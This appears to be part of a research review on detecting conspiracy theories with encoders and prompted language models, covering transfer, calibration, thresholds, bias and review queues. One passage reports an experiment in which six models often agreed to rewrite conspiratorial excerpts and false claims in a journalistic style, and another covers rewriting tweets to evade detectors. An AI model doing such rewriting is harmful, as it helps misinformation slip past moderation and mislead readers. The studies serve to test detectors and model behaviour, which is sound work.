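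The frame-guided prompt led to nearly the same trade-off as the few-shot prompt. Its recall was 14 points higher than the zero-shot prompt's, compared with 15 points for the few-shot prompt, while precision was lower and F1 hardly changed. In a hypothetical collection with 100 conspiratorial texts, a zero-shot prompt with 50 per cent precision and 55 per cent recall would find 55 of them and also flag 55 harmless texts. If adding examples changed precision to 41 per cent and recall to 70 per cent, the model would find 70 conspiratorial texts but flag about 101 harmless ones. F1 would be 0.52 in both cases, although the second prompt would produce nearly twice as many false positives.

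Adding FrameNet information had no visible effect on the labels beyond the effect of the examples. Model size mattered slightly more, as the version with 70 billion parameters scored about 3 F1 points higher than the one with 8 billion.

The choice of prompt affected how well Llama marked the elements much more than how well it classified the texts. The zero-shot prompt's F1 was 15 to 16 points lower than the other two prompts' for secrecy and 5 to 6 points lower for calls to action. The other two prompts therefore made the model much better at finding secrecy but no better overall at deciding which texts were conspiratorial. This does not prove that secrecy is irrelevant to the decision, because Llama had to give the label before the spans. A fairer test would have the model mark the plan and the secrecy before labeling the text.

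The researchers then ran the prompts on messages from 15 new Telegram groups. They compared the few-shot and frame-guided versions using Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player's rating rises after each win. Annotators' judgements decided which prompt won. Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, the researchers recalculated them with the same results shuffled 1,000 times. The frame-guided prompt had the higher rating in 830 of these runs for labels, but in only 213 for spans.

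The advantage for labels is weak evidence that FrameNet helps with unfamiliar channels. Every run used the same judgements, so even a small advantage could put one prompt ahead most of the time. This does not mean that the frame-guided prompt labelled 83 per cent of the messages better. The annotators also agreed poorly on the labels of these messages.

### Marked words as explanations

The case for using narrative structure is stronger when the aim is to explain why a model flagged a post. A model that justifies its decision in its own words can supply a plan that the writer never mentioned, as GPT-3.5 did with the post about peer review. If the model has to mark the words that state the plan, a moderator can check whether those words appear in the post and whether they describe a plan. Spanakis and colleagues automate the first check with a program that searches the original text for each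 marked passage. It allows for small differences, such as capitalization or minor misspellings, but prevents the model from making up a quotation.

A marked span is useful only if it contains enough of the story. Two of the *Conspiracy Frame* researchers examined 60 cases in which annotators had preferred one prompt's spans to the other's, to see why, and found that the preferred spans were usually more complete. In a text about vaccine propaganda, the frame-guided prompt produced the span "trying to put in your head" as the secret, while the few-shot prompt produced only "captured". A moderator can get some idea of the alleged manipulation from the first span but would need the rest of the sentence to make sense of the second.

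A model told to look for a plan and a secret may find them where there are none. The researchers noticed that the frame-guided prompt sometimes led the model to force harmless context into the template, especially in simpler texts. The prompt would need to make it easy for the model to answer "empty" for each element, and a moderator would need to treat that answer as a reason to doubt the flag.

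It is also unclear how much these explanations help in practice. Spanakis and colleagues did not have people systematically evaluate their extracted markers, and the *Conspiracy Frame* annotators chose between spans but did not use them to review flagged posts. Researchers could test this by giving moderators the same flagged posts with and without the marked spans and measuring how many false positives they catch.

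When a detector mistakes reporting or sarcasm for a conspiracy theory, the spans it marks could make the mistake look more convincing. If it flagged the reporter's post about the water leaflets, it could correctly mark the water company as the perpetrator, the sedatives as the plan, "covering it up" as the secret and the townspeople as the victims. A hurried moderator would see a complete conspiracy theory. PAN, PsyCoMark and the Conspiracy Frame have no marker for the most important words in the post, "Leaflets in the town centre claim that".

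## Whether detectors recognise new theories and altered wording

A detector trained on old conspiracy theories should recognise a new one with a different culprit if it has learned the form of a conspiracy theory, but it should do much worse once the names change if it has mostly learned vocabulary. This matters most to people watching for early signs of a theory, before anyone has labelled examples of it.

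### From one epidemic to the next

Schlicht and colleagues simulated the start of an epidemic by training encoders on tweets about earlier diseases and testing them on COVID-19 and monkeypox. They chose these two diseases because the encoders' general training text ends in 2018 or 2019, before either outbreak. For comparison, they trained encoders on conspiracy tweets about climate change and about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell.

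The table gives the results for RoBERTa. The rows for flagging everything are calculated from the prevalence.

| Tested on | Trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | COVID-19 | 81% | 83% | 0.82 |
| COVID-19 | Ebola, Zika | 70% | 66% | 0.68 |
| COVID-19 | Zika | 72% | 58% | 0.64 |
| COVID-19 | climate change | 63% | 69% | 0.66 |
| COVID-19 | *flagging everything* | 51% | 100% | 0.67 |
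| Monkeypox | monkeypox | 72% | 61% | 0.66 |
| Monkeypox | Ebola, Zika, COVID-19 | 57% | 71% | 0.63 |
| Monkeypox | Zika, COVID-19 | 56% | 68% | 0.62 |
| Monkeypox | COVID-19 | 43% | 71% | 0.54 |
| Monkeypox | climate change, Epstein and Maxwell | 28% | 57% | 0.37 |
| Monkeypox | *flagging everything* | 19% | 100% | 0.33 |

RoBERTa scored almost as well on monkeypox tweets after training on all three earlier epidemics as it did after training on monkeypox itself. With the earlier epidemics as training data, it found more of the conspiratorial tweets but also flagged more harmless ones.

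On COVID-19, RoBERTa's F1 of 0.68 is barely higher than the score from flagging every tweet, which is high because half the tweets are conspiratorial. But RoBERTa could somewhat distinguish conspiratorial tweets from harmless ones, flagging 66 per cent of the former and about 29 per cent of the latter. After training on COVID-19 tweets, it flagged 83 and 20 per cent respectively.

The researchers also tested a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies. On COVID-19, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.46 when they replaced the COVID-19 training tweets with tweets about Ebola and Zika. RoBERTa's F1 fell about half as much, which is decent evidence that encoders learn more than a list of suspicious words.

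Prompted models may depend even less on whether their training text covered a subject. The version of GPT-3.5 that Schlicht and colleagues tested was trained on text up to September 2021, before the 2022 monkeypox outbreak. With the annotators' definition in the prompt, it reached an F1 of 0.69 on the monkeypox tweets. GPT-4o, whose training text covers the outbreak, reached 0.70.

However, monkeypox was not a very severe test, since its conspiracy theories reused a lot from those about COVID-19. Their most typical terms included "Bill Gates" and "plandemic". A theory with a new culprit as well as a new disease would be harder to recognise.

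### Shared motifs or shared proportions

Schlicht and colleagues explain the results in terms of narrative motifs, the recurring combinations of agent, action and target that Samory and Mitra found on Reddit. They suggest that COVID-19 theories contain more motifs because the pandemic attracted so much attention. An encoder trained on Ebola and Zika would have learned only some of these, so it would miss many conspiratorial tweets about COVID-19. An encoder trained on COVID-19 would have learned motifs that were absent from monkeypox theories, and would wrongly flag harmless monkeypox tweets that resembled them.

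Two other observations fit this account. When the researchers mapped the tweets by meaning, conspiratorial tweets about different diseases overlapped more than harmless ones did. The words most typical of conspiratorial tweets tended to name powerful agents, such as "big pharma" for Ebola, "Rockefeller" for Zika and "deep state" for COVID-19. Harmless tweets more often named the people affected, such as patients or children.

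But the researchers did not label motifs in the tweets, so they could not check directly whether shared motifs caused the transfer. Shared vocabulary could explain some of the transfer. Encoders trained on Ebola and Zika did poorly on COVID-19 tweets containing most of the typical conspiracy terms, but better on those containing "agenda" or "nwo". "Agenda" was also one of the most typical words of the Zika theories.

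The share of conspiratorial tweets in the training data may matter too. They make up 51 per cent of the COVID-19 tweets but 19 per cent of the monkeypox tweets, so an encoder trained only on COVID-19 may flag too many monkeypox tweets because conspiracy theories were more common in its training data. Adding the Ebola and Zika tweets lowered the share in the training data to about 24 per cent and reduced the number of harmless monkeypox tweets that RoBERTa flagged from about 234 to 136, with almost no change in recall. That improvement could be due to more varied motifs or to a share closer to that in the monkeypox tweets.

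The proportion of conspiratorial examples in the training set can't explain every result. Adding Ebola tweets to the Zika training set lowered that proportion, yet recall on COVID-19 rose from 58 to 66 per cent. To separate the two explanations, a team could remove conspiratorial COVID-19 tweets from the training set until they made up 19 per cent of it, then test the encoder on monkeypox again.

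### Detectors trained on keyword searches

The weakest results on monkeypox tweets came from training on tweets about climate change, Epstein and Maxwell, after which RoBERTa reached an F1 of only 0.37. According to Pustet and colleagues, the researchers who compiled the training tweets had searched for terms such as "epsteincoverup" and "PedophileIsland", and a classifier tested within that collection reached a macro F1 of 0.90. A high score within a keyword-built collection is therefore a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The keywords may not be the main reason for the low score, though, because there were only 650 training tweets and they covered very different subjects.

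Pustet and colleagues' encoder achieved good results without keyword filters. Its macro F1 of 0.85 on German Telegram messages is close to the scores they cite for English detectors built on keyword searches. But they did not run a keyword-trained detector on their unfiltered messages, which would have been the most direct test of keyword bias.

One team tested whether its encoder still worked on later messages from other channels. The training messages ended in December 2021. The team labelled 1,000 messages from the following three months and another 1,000 from April 2022 to July 2023, leaving out those that were too short. At least nine in ten of the channels were not in the training data.

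| | Original test | Up to March 2022 | April 2022 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial share | 33% | 11% | 13% |
| Precision | 83% | 64% | 64% |
| Recall | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The lower share of conspiratorial messages is enough to explain the drop in F1, without assuming that the encoder became outdated. With its original error rates, the encoder would have had an F1 of about 0.63 on the first new set and 0.66 on the second, and it did slightly better on both. Recall was lower in the last period, but only by about five messages out of 88.

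This is good evidence that a detector can keep working for at least a year and a half within one online movement. It is weaker evidence that a detector can recognise altered wording, because the movement's members may have kept much of their vocabulary when they took up new subjects.

Detectors seem to find messages more often when they tell more of the conspiracy story. Pustet and colleagues compared messages that contained at least two of three elements (actor, strategy and goal) with messages that contained only one. Their encoder found 82 per cent of the fuller messages and 61 per cent of the others. GPT-4 (June 2023 version) found 88 and 69 per cent. Fuller messages probably also contain more telltale words, so vocabulary may explain some or all of the difference.

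### Hiding the topic words

A more direct test is to remove the vocabulary. In 2023, Fort and colleagues tested whether a classifier could transfer from one subject to another, such as from vaccines to climate change, using documents from the LOCO collection. As Schlicht and colleagues describe the method, it replaces subject-specific words with their parts of speech. The accusation about the water would become something like this:

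> The NOUN NOUN is putting NOUN in our NOUN to keep us quiet.

A classifier that still recognised this as conspiratorial could not be relying on the words "sedatives" or "water". But it might be relying on the style of particular websites, since LOCO's documents come from conspiracy and mainstream sites, which differ in more than their subjects. Mompelat and colleagues found that many of the documents from conspiracy sites express no conspiracy belief. Fort and colleagues also split the documents into training and test sets at random, whereas a test on later events would be closer to what a monitor faces.

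*ConspirED* tests models on later events, but the models identify habits of reasoning, or traits, in texts already known to be conspiratorial. A small classifier trained on the dataset's pre-2020 events identified the dominant trait in excerpts about later events with a macro F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.17 for always choosing the most common trait and 0.70 for people. Llama 3.1, which received guidelines but no examples, reached 0.59.

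These habits therefore seem fairly recognisable across subjects. Measuring how much the change of subject lowered the small classifier's performance would also require its score on unseen excerpts about older events.

### How claims change over time

The wording of a single theory can also change. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (May 2026) examines whether COVID-19 claims on Twitter lasted longer when their wording changed, using posts from January 2020 to November 2022.

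The researchers took keywords from 562 fact-checking articles, turned them into 37 search patterns and applied these to 2.77 billion posts. GPT-4o-mini then removed about 22 per cent of the matches as irrelevant, which left 446,829 posts, all in English.

Next, software compared the posts by meaning and linked any two whose similarity was above 0.88, where 1 is the maximum. All posts connected by such links counted as one claim. Posts at opposite ends of a chain of links can differ considerably, because small differences add up. A claim counted as dead after 30 days without a new post, and its lifespan ran from its first post to its last.

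The study measured change in three ways:

- **Meaning:** how far posts moved from the first post in the claim.
- **Types of word:** whether the share of words about health, family or risk, for example, changed sharply from one post to the next.
- **Story:** whether the actor, action or target changed category. In one claim about child trafficking, the actor changed from the national media to the Democratic Party.

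Among claims that survived their first day, those that had drifted furthest in meaning during that day lasted 27 per cent longer than those that had not drifted. Smaller drift made no difference. Changes to the story's actor, action or target had a larger association with survival. Four fifths of claims without such a change had died out after 10 days, compared with 25 days for claims with one. In a model that included all three types of change, a change of action was associated with a 68 per cent longer life, a change of actor with 46 per cent and a change of target with about 40 per cent.

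The researchers also read pairs of posts and found that people often simplified a claim, for instance by reducing it to the word "hoax", or adapted it to their own opinions.

The figures for changes in the story probably exaggerate how much changing helps a claim last. Long life can also cause change, because a claim that lasts for months appears in many more posts where it could change. The result for early drift is more convincing because the researchers measured drift before they knew how long the claim would last, and accounted for the number of early posts.

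A claim may also have survived without people continuing to believe it, because the filter selected posts relevant to conspiracy theories whether or not they endorsed one. Posts mocking a claim could therefore have prolonged its survival. In one of the paper's examples, a post about "people who proclaim" a theory is grouped under the same claim as a post that promotes it.

The study's results suggest that the culprit often changes in claims that last, so a detector that relies on one culprit's name is likely to miss later versions. A detector that looks for any actor doing secret harm would have a better chance of catching them. The study did not test any detector on old and new versions of a claim. The researchers recommend that moderators track the core claim instead of one full version of the story.

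### What a keyword search leaves out

The study's first step limits what it can show about new wording. The fact-checking articles date from February to June 2020, but the posts run until November 2022. A theory that appeared in 2021 would be included only if people discussed it in words that matched the patterns from early 2020.

The search also misses versions of an old theory that no longer contain any of the keywords. Suppose researchers followed the water rumour by searching for "sedatives" and "water company", and after a few weeks people started calling the water "sleepy tea". The new posts would not match the search, so after 30 days the researchers would record the rumour as dead, even if more people were spreading it than before.

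The collection therefore leaves out the most heavily reworded posts, which are the most likely to defeat a detector. It may also underestimate how long changing claims survive. The researchers had people check 100 posts from the collection, but this could reveal only irrelevant posts, not relevant ones the search had missed. The similarity threshold adds to the problem because a post that changes too much counts as the start of a new claim, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

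### Texts rewritten by language models

Language models can reword a theory much faster than people do. *ConspEmoLLM-v2* (2025) tests whether detectors still recognise conspiratorial tweets that have been rewritten in a neutral or positive tone. The paper's new model did considerably better than every other model on the rewritten tweets, and better than most but not all of them on the originals.

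The paper concludes that the other models rely too much on the typical sentiment of conspiracy theories. This is a drawback of using emotion to aid detection, as the original *ConspEmoLLM* did. Anger and fear are common in conspiratorial writing, but they are not part of the definition. An accusation that the water company is drugging the town is still a conspiracy theory when it is written in a cheerful tone. The results suggest that developers can make a detector less dependent on tone, but they don't show whether it would still work if a rewrite changed the culprit or the genre.

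An experiment in *ConspirED* tests whether language models agree to rewrite text, not whether detectors recognise the result. The researchers asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to rewrite 50 conspiratorial excerpts and 50 false claims from a fact-checking dataset in a more journalistic style. On average, the models complied without resistance for 40.3 per cent of the excerpts and 19.7 per cent of the false claims. The excerpts were several sentences long and the claims only one, so length may explain part of the difference.

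How well a model recognised conspiratorial reasoning did not predict how often it refused to rewrite conspiratorial excerpts. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were about equally good at identifying the traits, but Claude refused 44 per cent of the requests and GPT-4o 6 per cent.

Journalistic rewrites could be especially hard to classify, since detectors already have trouble distinguishing reporting from endorsement. A useful next step would be to test whether detectors can flag these rewrites without also flagging genuine news reports about the same theories.

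### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence comes from English. Pustet and colleagues tested models on German messages and found large differences between them. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.79 for conspiratorial messages when the prompt included a definition. Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English text, reached 0.63 at best when it had to answer yes or no. Its F1 fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced the definition with meaningless filler text. Both models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but they show why a team should test a model in the language it will monitor.

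Detectors can also do well in other languages. Pustet and colleagues cite a competition on Italian Telegram messages in which systems reached F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.86, though the messages appear to have been mostly about four theories. Researchers can't tell from scores on different collections whether one language is harder than another. They would need translations of the same texts, checked by people who know each country's slang and political references.

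Some evidence suggests that comparing texts by meaning works across languages. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added fictional propaganda campaigns to real data from 195 Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. In some campaigns, half the channels posted in English and half in Russian. A detector based on multilingual similarity of meaning found these as easily as campaigns in one language, provided that the campaigns posted often. But the detector looks for channels that coordinate their messages, whatever their topic, so it might not recognise conspiracy theories as well.

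### Who gets flagged by mistake

A detector can have a good average score and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. Schlicht and colleagues report scores by disease, and Pustet and colleagues report them by period, but neither team compares false positive rates across political groups or dialects.

Schlicht and colleagues examined 52 tweets that all three prompted models misclassified and all three encoders classified correctly. All but one of these tweets were harmless, and many contained political content or criticised mainstream medicine. Another 38 tweets produced the opposite result. Most of these were conspiratorial, and about a third of the 38 involved theories with racial or political aims. Switching from an encoder to a prompted model could therefore help to catch theories about race but also wrongly flag more political critics. These samples are small and unusual,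 so the pattern needs checking on ordinary posts.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured uneven errors directly, though for detectors of coordinated campaigns. They set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80 per cent of the fictional campaign channels, then counted how many real channels it wrongly flagged. For campaigns that posted often, the detector based on meaning flagged almost none. For the quiet campaign that was hardest to find, it flagged 16.6 per cent of real channels, and the rate varied widely by perspective:

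| Real channels | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

A second detector, which compared wording instead of meaning, produced a very different pattern. In a test on a campaign during the war between Iran and Israel, it flagged 62.5 per cent of the Israeli channels and 8 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only eight Israeli channels, but the contrast suggests that a team cannot assume a new detector will have the same bias as its old one.

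Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the errors to channels within a group posting similar content, since those that relay the same news agencies can look coordinated. A conspiracy detector might not misjudge the same channels, and may be more likely to flag fact-checkers, who write about conspiracy theories every day and have to repeat the claims they debunk. A team could check this by having people label posts from fact-checkers, various political groups and ordinary users, then comparing how often the detector flags harmless posts from each.

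## How thresholds, prevalence and human review change the errors

Two teams can run the same detector on the same posts and make very different errors if one flags every post that scores above 0.1 and the other flags only those above 0.9. The lower threshold produces more false alarms but misses fewer conspiracy theories. The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common conspiracy theories are among the posts, which neither team controls.

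### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose a detector gives a post a probability p of being conspiratorial. Flagging the post is a mistake if the post is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is 1 − p times the cost of a false positive (C_FP). The expected cost of leaving the post alone is p times the cost of a false negative (C_FN). If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging is cheaper when

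(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The best threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. A platform that considers a wrongly hidden post nine times as bad as a missed one can weight the two errors at 0.9 and 0.1, so it should flag only posts with a probability above 0.9. A monitoring group with the opposite priorities should flag everything above 0.1. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

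If the neighbour's joke about the sedatives and the bin collection gets a probability of 0.6, the monitoring group would flag it for an analyst to read and the platform would leave it alone. Both would be right, because missed cases and false alarms do different amounts of harm in each setting. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a paper on evidence about AI-generated images and video, argues that a threshold is meaningful only in relation to the action it triggers. It accepts a sensitive detector for internal review but asks for stronger corroboration before a public label, and stronger still before anyone loses income. One organisation may therefore need several thresholds for the same score.

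It is difficult to decide how much weight to give missed posts relative to false positives. Tschofenig and colleagues simulated what would happen if a platform hid between 20 and 95 per cent of posts endorsing conspiracy theories from the contacts of the people who wrote them. Such simulations can help estimate the harm of a missed post, but this one included no harmless posts, so it cannot help estimate the harm of a false positive. A team that is unsure how to weigh the two errors can at least try several ratios and see whether its decisions change.

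### Scores that work as probabilities

Setting the threshold by weighing the harm of false positives against that of false negatives requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 90 per cent of posts scored 0.9, for example, are conspiratorial. A team can check this by grouping labelled posts by score and counting the conspiratorial ones in each group. If only 60 per cent of posts scored 0.9 are conspiratorial, a platform that hides them will wrongly hide about four in ten, rather than the one in ten it expected.

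People also choose thresholds for reasons other than how bad they consider each kind of error. Macko moved the threshold of the fine-tuned Qwen3 model to 0.7 in a competition that ranked systems by macro F1, which doesn't depend on such preferences. If the model's probabilities were calibrated, 0.7 would be the right threshold for someone who thinks a false positive is 2.3 times as bad as a miss.

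A prompted LLM that answers only yes or no offers no threshold to adjust. Rewording the prompt can make the model flag more or fewer texts, but the effect is hard to predict. When La Rocca and colleagues added a definition to their prompt for classifying YouTube videos, the recall of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92 to 85 per cent and its precision rose from 57 to 62 per cent. The same change made Mistral 7B flag many more videos, with recall rising from 67 to 89 per cent and precision falling from 65 to 52 per cent.

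Some services also report the probability that the model gave to the first word of its answer. Schlicht and colleagues collected these probabilities for GPT-4o, using prompts with a definition. On the Ebola tweets, the median was 99.9 per cent and the average 98.3 per cent. Most of the answers were "no", so the average mostly reflects those answers rather than the flags. But even if the model had been certain of every "no", its average probability for a "yes" would still be about 81 per cent, and only about 45 per cent of the flags were correct. Using these probabilities in the cost rule would probably produce far too many flags.

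Another option is to ask the question in three wordings and flag a post only if all three answers are "yes", which is stricter than a majority vote. However, three answers allow only three thresholds (at least one, at least two or all three "yes").

Changing the model can also unintentionally make a system stricter or looser. Kath and colleagues describe research on abusive language in which GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2, both tuned on human feedback, labelled too many texts abusive, while two older models tuned only to follow instructions labelled too few. La Rocca and colleagues suspect that a similar bias from training explains why most of their models flagged so many harmless videos.

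### Normalized expected cost on YouTube

La Rocca and colleagues used 2,515 videos from the YouNICon dataset, 897 of them labelled conspiratorial. They gave each video's title, description, transcript and top comments to several open models from 2023 and 2024. The models had to answer 1 if the video "talks about" a conspiracy theory and 0 if not, without justifying the answer. One model also received the thumbnail, but was among the worst performers. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on most of the videos and tested it on the 17.5 per cent they had held back.

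To compare the models, they calculated the expected cost per video. This uses the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless videos that a model flags:

expected cost = prevalence × (1 − recall) × C_FN + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × C_FP

An expected cost of 0.2 is hard to interpret by itself, so the normalized expected cost divides it by the cost of flagging everything or of flagging nothing, whichever is lower. A result below 1 means that the model is better than both policies, and a result above 1 means that the team would do better without the model.

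Llama 3.3 70B, when given the definition, missed about 133 of the 897 conspiratorial videos and flagged about 472 of the 1,618 harmless ones. With a weight of 0.5 on each error, the model's errors total 302.5, while flagging nothing would total 448.5. The normalized cost is the ratio of the two, 0.67. With a weight of 0.9 on a false positive and 0.1 on a miss, the model's total is about 438 and the total for flagging nothing is only 89.7, so the normalized cost is 4.88.

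| | Precision | Recall | Equal costs | Misses cost 9 times more | False positives cost 9 times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing | – | 0% | 1.00 | 4.99 | 1.00 |
| Flagging everything | 35.7% | 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 16.23 |
| RoBERTa | 69.5% | 63.3% | 0.69 | 2.13 | 3.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, definition | 61.8% | 85.2% | 0.67 | 1.03 | 4.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, simple prompt | 56.7% | 92.0% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 6.41 |
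| Mistral 7B, simple prompt | 64.5% | 67.4% | 0.70 | 1.83 | 3.67 |
| Gemma 7B, simple prompt | 42.1% | 96.8% | 1.36 | 0.90 | 12.00 |

When false positives were weighted nine times as heavily as misses, flagging nothing outperformed every model in the study. Each correct flag reduces the total penalty by 0.1 and each wrong one adds 0.9, so a detector needs more than nine correct flags for every wrong one to do better than flagging nothing. That requires a precision above 90 per cent, and no model exceeded 69.5 per cent.

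If a miss counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the baseline to beat is flagging every video. A model beats it only if fewer than 10 per cent of the videos it leaves unflagged are conspiratorial. Llama 3.3 70B met this threshold with the simple prompt (6.8 per cent) but narrowly exceeded it with the definition (10.4 per cent).

These results apply only to fixed operating points, with one combination of precision and recall for each model and prompt. A model with an adjustable threshold might have done better by flagging fewer videos. If it had flagged only its 200 highest-scoring videos and been right about 190 of them, its normalized cost would have been 0.89, even with false positives weighted nine times as heavily as missed videos. The study shows that these models, as the researchers set them up, were unsuitable for a very cautious user, but it doesn't rule out that another threshold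 would have worked.

Annotators may also have caused some of the errors. When the researchers reread a sample of the errors, they found many labels that did not fit YouNICon's rules. The annotators had used only the title, description, tags and first 1,000 characters of the transcript, and some videos introduce a conspiracy theory much later. A model that received more of the transcript could flag such a video correctly and still have it counted as a false positive.

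### When conspiracy theories are rare

About 36 per cent of these videos are conspiratorial, a much higher share than on YouTube as a whole. If only this share changes, a model's recall and false positive rate stay the same, but its precision changes. Llama 3.3 70B with the definition had a recall of 85.2 per cent and, from the counts above, a false positive rate of about 29 per cent. The table applies these rates to 10,000 videos.

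| Prevalence | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,260 | 1,460 | 74% |
| 35.7% | 3,039 | 1,878 | 62% |
| 5% | 426 | 2,774 | 13% |
| 1% | 85 | 2,891 | 3% |

At a prevalence of 5 per cent, which La Rocca and colleagues consider an upper bound for YouTube, the model would raise more than six false alarms for every correct flag. If false alarms and misses were weighted equally, none of their models would do better than flagging nothing. RoBERTa would come closest, with a normalized cost of 3.65.

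Prevalence can also change which model is best. When misses were weighted nine times as heavily as false alarms, RoBERTa was one of the worst models on the original collection. At 5 per cent prevalence, it would be the best, with a normalized cost of 0.73, compared with 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B with the simple prompt. RoBERTa flags fewer harmless videos, which matters more when nearly all videos are harmless.

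Even a calibrated probability becomes wrong when prevalence changes. To correct it, a team can convert the probability to odds and multiply them by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. A video with a probability of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. If prevalence falls from 35.7 to 5 per cent, the prevalence odds fall from about 0.55 to 0.053, a factor of about 10.5. The video's odds then fall to about 0.85, a probability of 0.46, so a platform with a threshold of 0.9 would no longer flag it.

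These calculations assume that the harmless videos are as easy to mistake for conspiracy theories as those in the test, which can be far from true. La Rocca and colleagues also ran three of their models on 6,943 English videos sampled at random from a large collection of freely licensed ones. The models flagged only 1.6 per cent, whereas with a false positive rate of 29 per cent they would have flagged more than a quarter.

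The harmless videos probably explain the difference. YouNICon's videos come from channels already associated with conspiracy theories, so many of the harmless ones are likely to cover similar subjects in a similar tone. The random sample includes a lot of educational material. A precision of 13 per cent is therefore probably too low an estimate for YouTube as a whole, but more realistic for a collection in which conspiracy theories are rare and most of the other videos resemble them.

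Although the share of flagged videos was low, most of the flags that people checked were wrong. They checked only videos on which Llama and Mistral disagreed, and the published scores correspond to 12 correct flags out of 28 for Llama and 3 out of 40 for Mistral. Mistral's precision had been the second highest on YouNICon, so a ranking on one collection can carry over poorly to another.

### Correcting the scores

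A team with labelled posts can recalibrate a detector by replacing each score with the share of posts at that score that were conspiratorial. If 60 per cent of the posts with a score of 0.9 were conspiratorial, 0.9 becomes 0.6. The team can then use the scores to set a threshold that weighs the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed posts. Recalibration hardly changes the order of the posts, however, so a joke that scored higher than a sincere accusation will usually still do so.

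The labelled posts also have to resemble the new ones. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* warns that confidence can shift with language and genre, and that a precise score is misleading if the calibration set contains little evidence about the kind of case being scored. A detector calibrated on English tweets may be badly wrong about German Telegram messages.

Schlicht and colleagues tested batch calibration, a method that needs no labels. The software runs the model on 100 texts and averages the probability of each possible first word of the answer. It then divides the probabilities for new texts by these averages to correct for a general bias towards one answer. The table shows the effect on GPT-4o with a definition in the prompt, averaged over five wordings.

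| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | 45% → 53% | 88% → 68% | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| Zika | 53% → 62% | 91% → 59% | 0.67 → 0.60 |
| COVID-19 | 73% → 79% | 92% → 45% | 0.82 → 0.57 |
| Monkeypox | 55% → 67% | 94% → 61% | 0.69 → 0.63 |

Batch calibration raised precision on all four diseases, but it lowered recall so much that F1 fell too. Llama 3 did slightly better with it on Ebola, but most combinations of model and disease did worse. The researchers don't recommend it for this task, although they think it could help someone who mainly wants higher precision.

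The fall in recall on Ebola is odd, because dividing by the averages should favour the rarer answer, which was "yes". It may have happened because the division also favoured other words that the model rarely uses, and the software counted any answer except "yes" as a "no".

This experiment is only weak evidence about calibration in general, because it tested whether removing a bias improved the labels and did not check whether 90 per cent of the texts scored 0.9 were conspiratorial.

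### A review queue with numbers

With human reviewers, a team has a third option besides flagging a post and leaving it alone. Let the cost of reviewing one post be C_R, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. Review is cheaper than leaving the post alone if p × C_FN is greater than C_R. It is cheaper than acting automatically if (1 − p) × C_FP is greater than C_R. This gives two thresholds:

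lower threshold = C_R ÷ C_FN

upper threshold = 1 − C_R ÷ C_FP

Suppose a platform assigns a penalty of 9 to a wrongly hidden post, 1 to a missed one and 0.2 to a review. It should leave up posts scoring below 0.2, automatically hide those above about 0.98 and send the rest to reviewers. If the penalty for a review were 0.9 or more, the two thresholds would meet or cross, and the platform should instead use a single threshold of 0.9 with no review.

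In this invented example, 10,000 posts arrive in a day, 500 of them are conspiratorial, and a calibrated detector scores them as follows.

| Score | Posts | Conspiratorial | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.98 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.9 to 0.98 | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 500 | 206 | 294 |
| Below 0.2 | 9,300 | 101 | 9,199 |

The queue contains the 600 posts in the two middle rows, half of them conspiratorial. The next table compares five ways of handling the day's posts. In the last two, each reviewer misjudges 10 per cent of the posts in the queue.

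| Procedure | Harmless posts hidden | Conspiratorial posts missed | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide nothing | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Hide everything above 0.9 | 7 | 307 | 0 | 370 |
| Review the queue, no mistakes | 1 | 101 | 600 | 230 |
| Review the queue, 10% mistakes | 31 | 131 | 600 | 530 |
| The same, but a second reviewer must agree before a post is hidden | 4 | 158 | 900 | 374 |

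Perfect reviewers cut the cost by more than a third compared with the single threshold. But if reviewers are wrong one time in ten, the platform would do better to hide nothing, because they wrongly hide 30 of the 300 harmless posts in the queue, at a cost of 9 each. Requiring a second opinion prevents most of these mistakes, but the extra reviews and missed posts leave the total cost about the same as without any review.

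A better way to deal with reviewers' mistakes is to send them fewer doubtful posts. With a 10 per cent error rate and one reviewer per post, the expected cost of reviewing a post becomes 1.1 − 0.8p. This is lower than the cost of either alternative only for scores between about 0.61 and 0.96. Reviewers would then mostly check posts that the detector scores as probably conspiratorial. This protects people who criticise conspiracy theories but misses more posts that hint at them.

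The second-opinion result in the table also depends on the two reviewers making independent mistakes. That assumption is optimistic for irony and political criticism, because a post that misleads one reader may well mislead the next.

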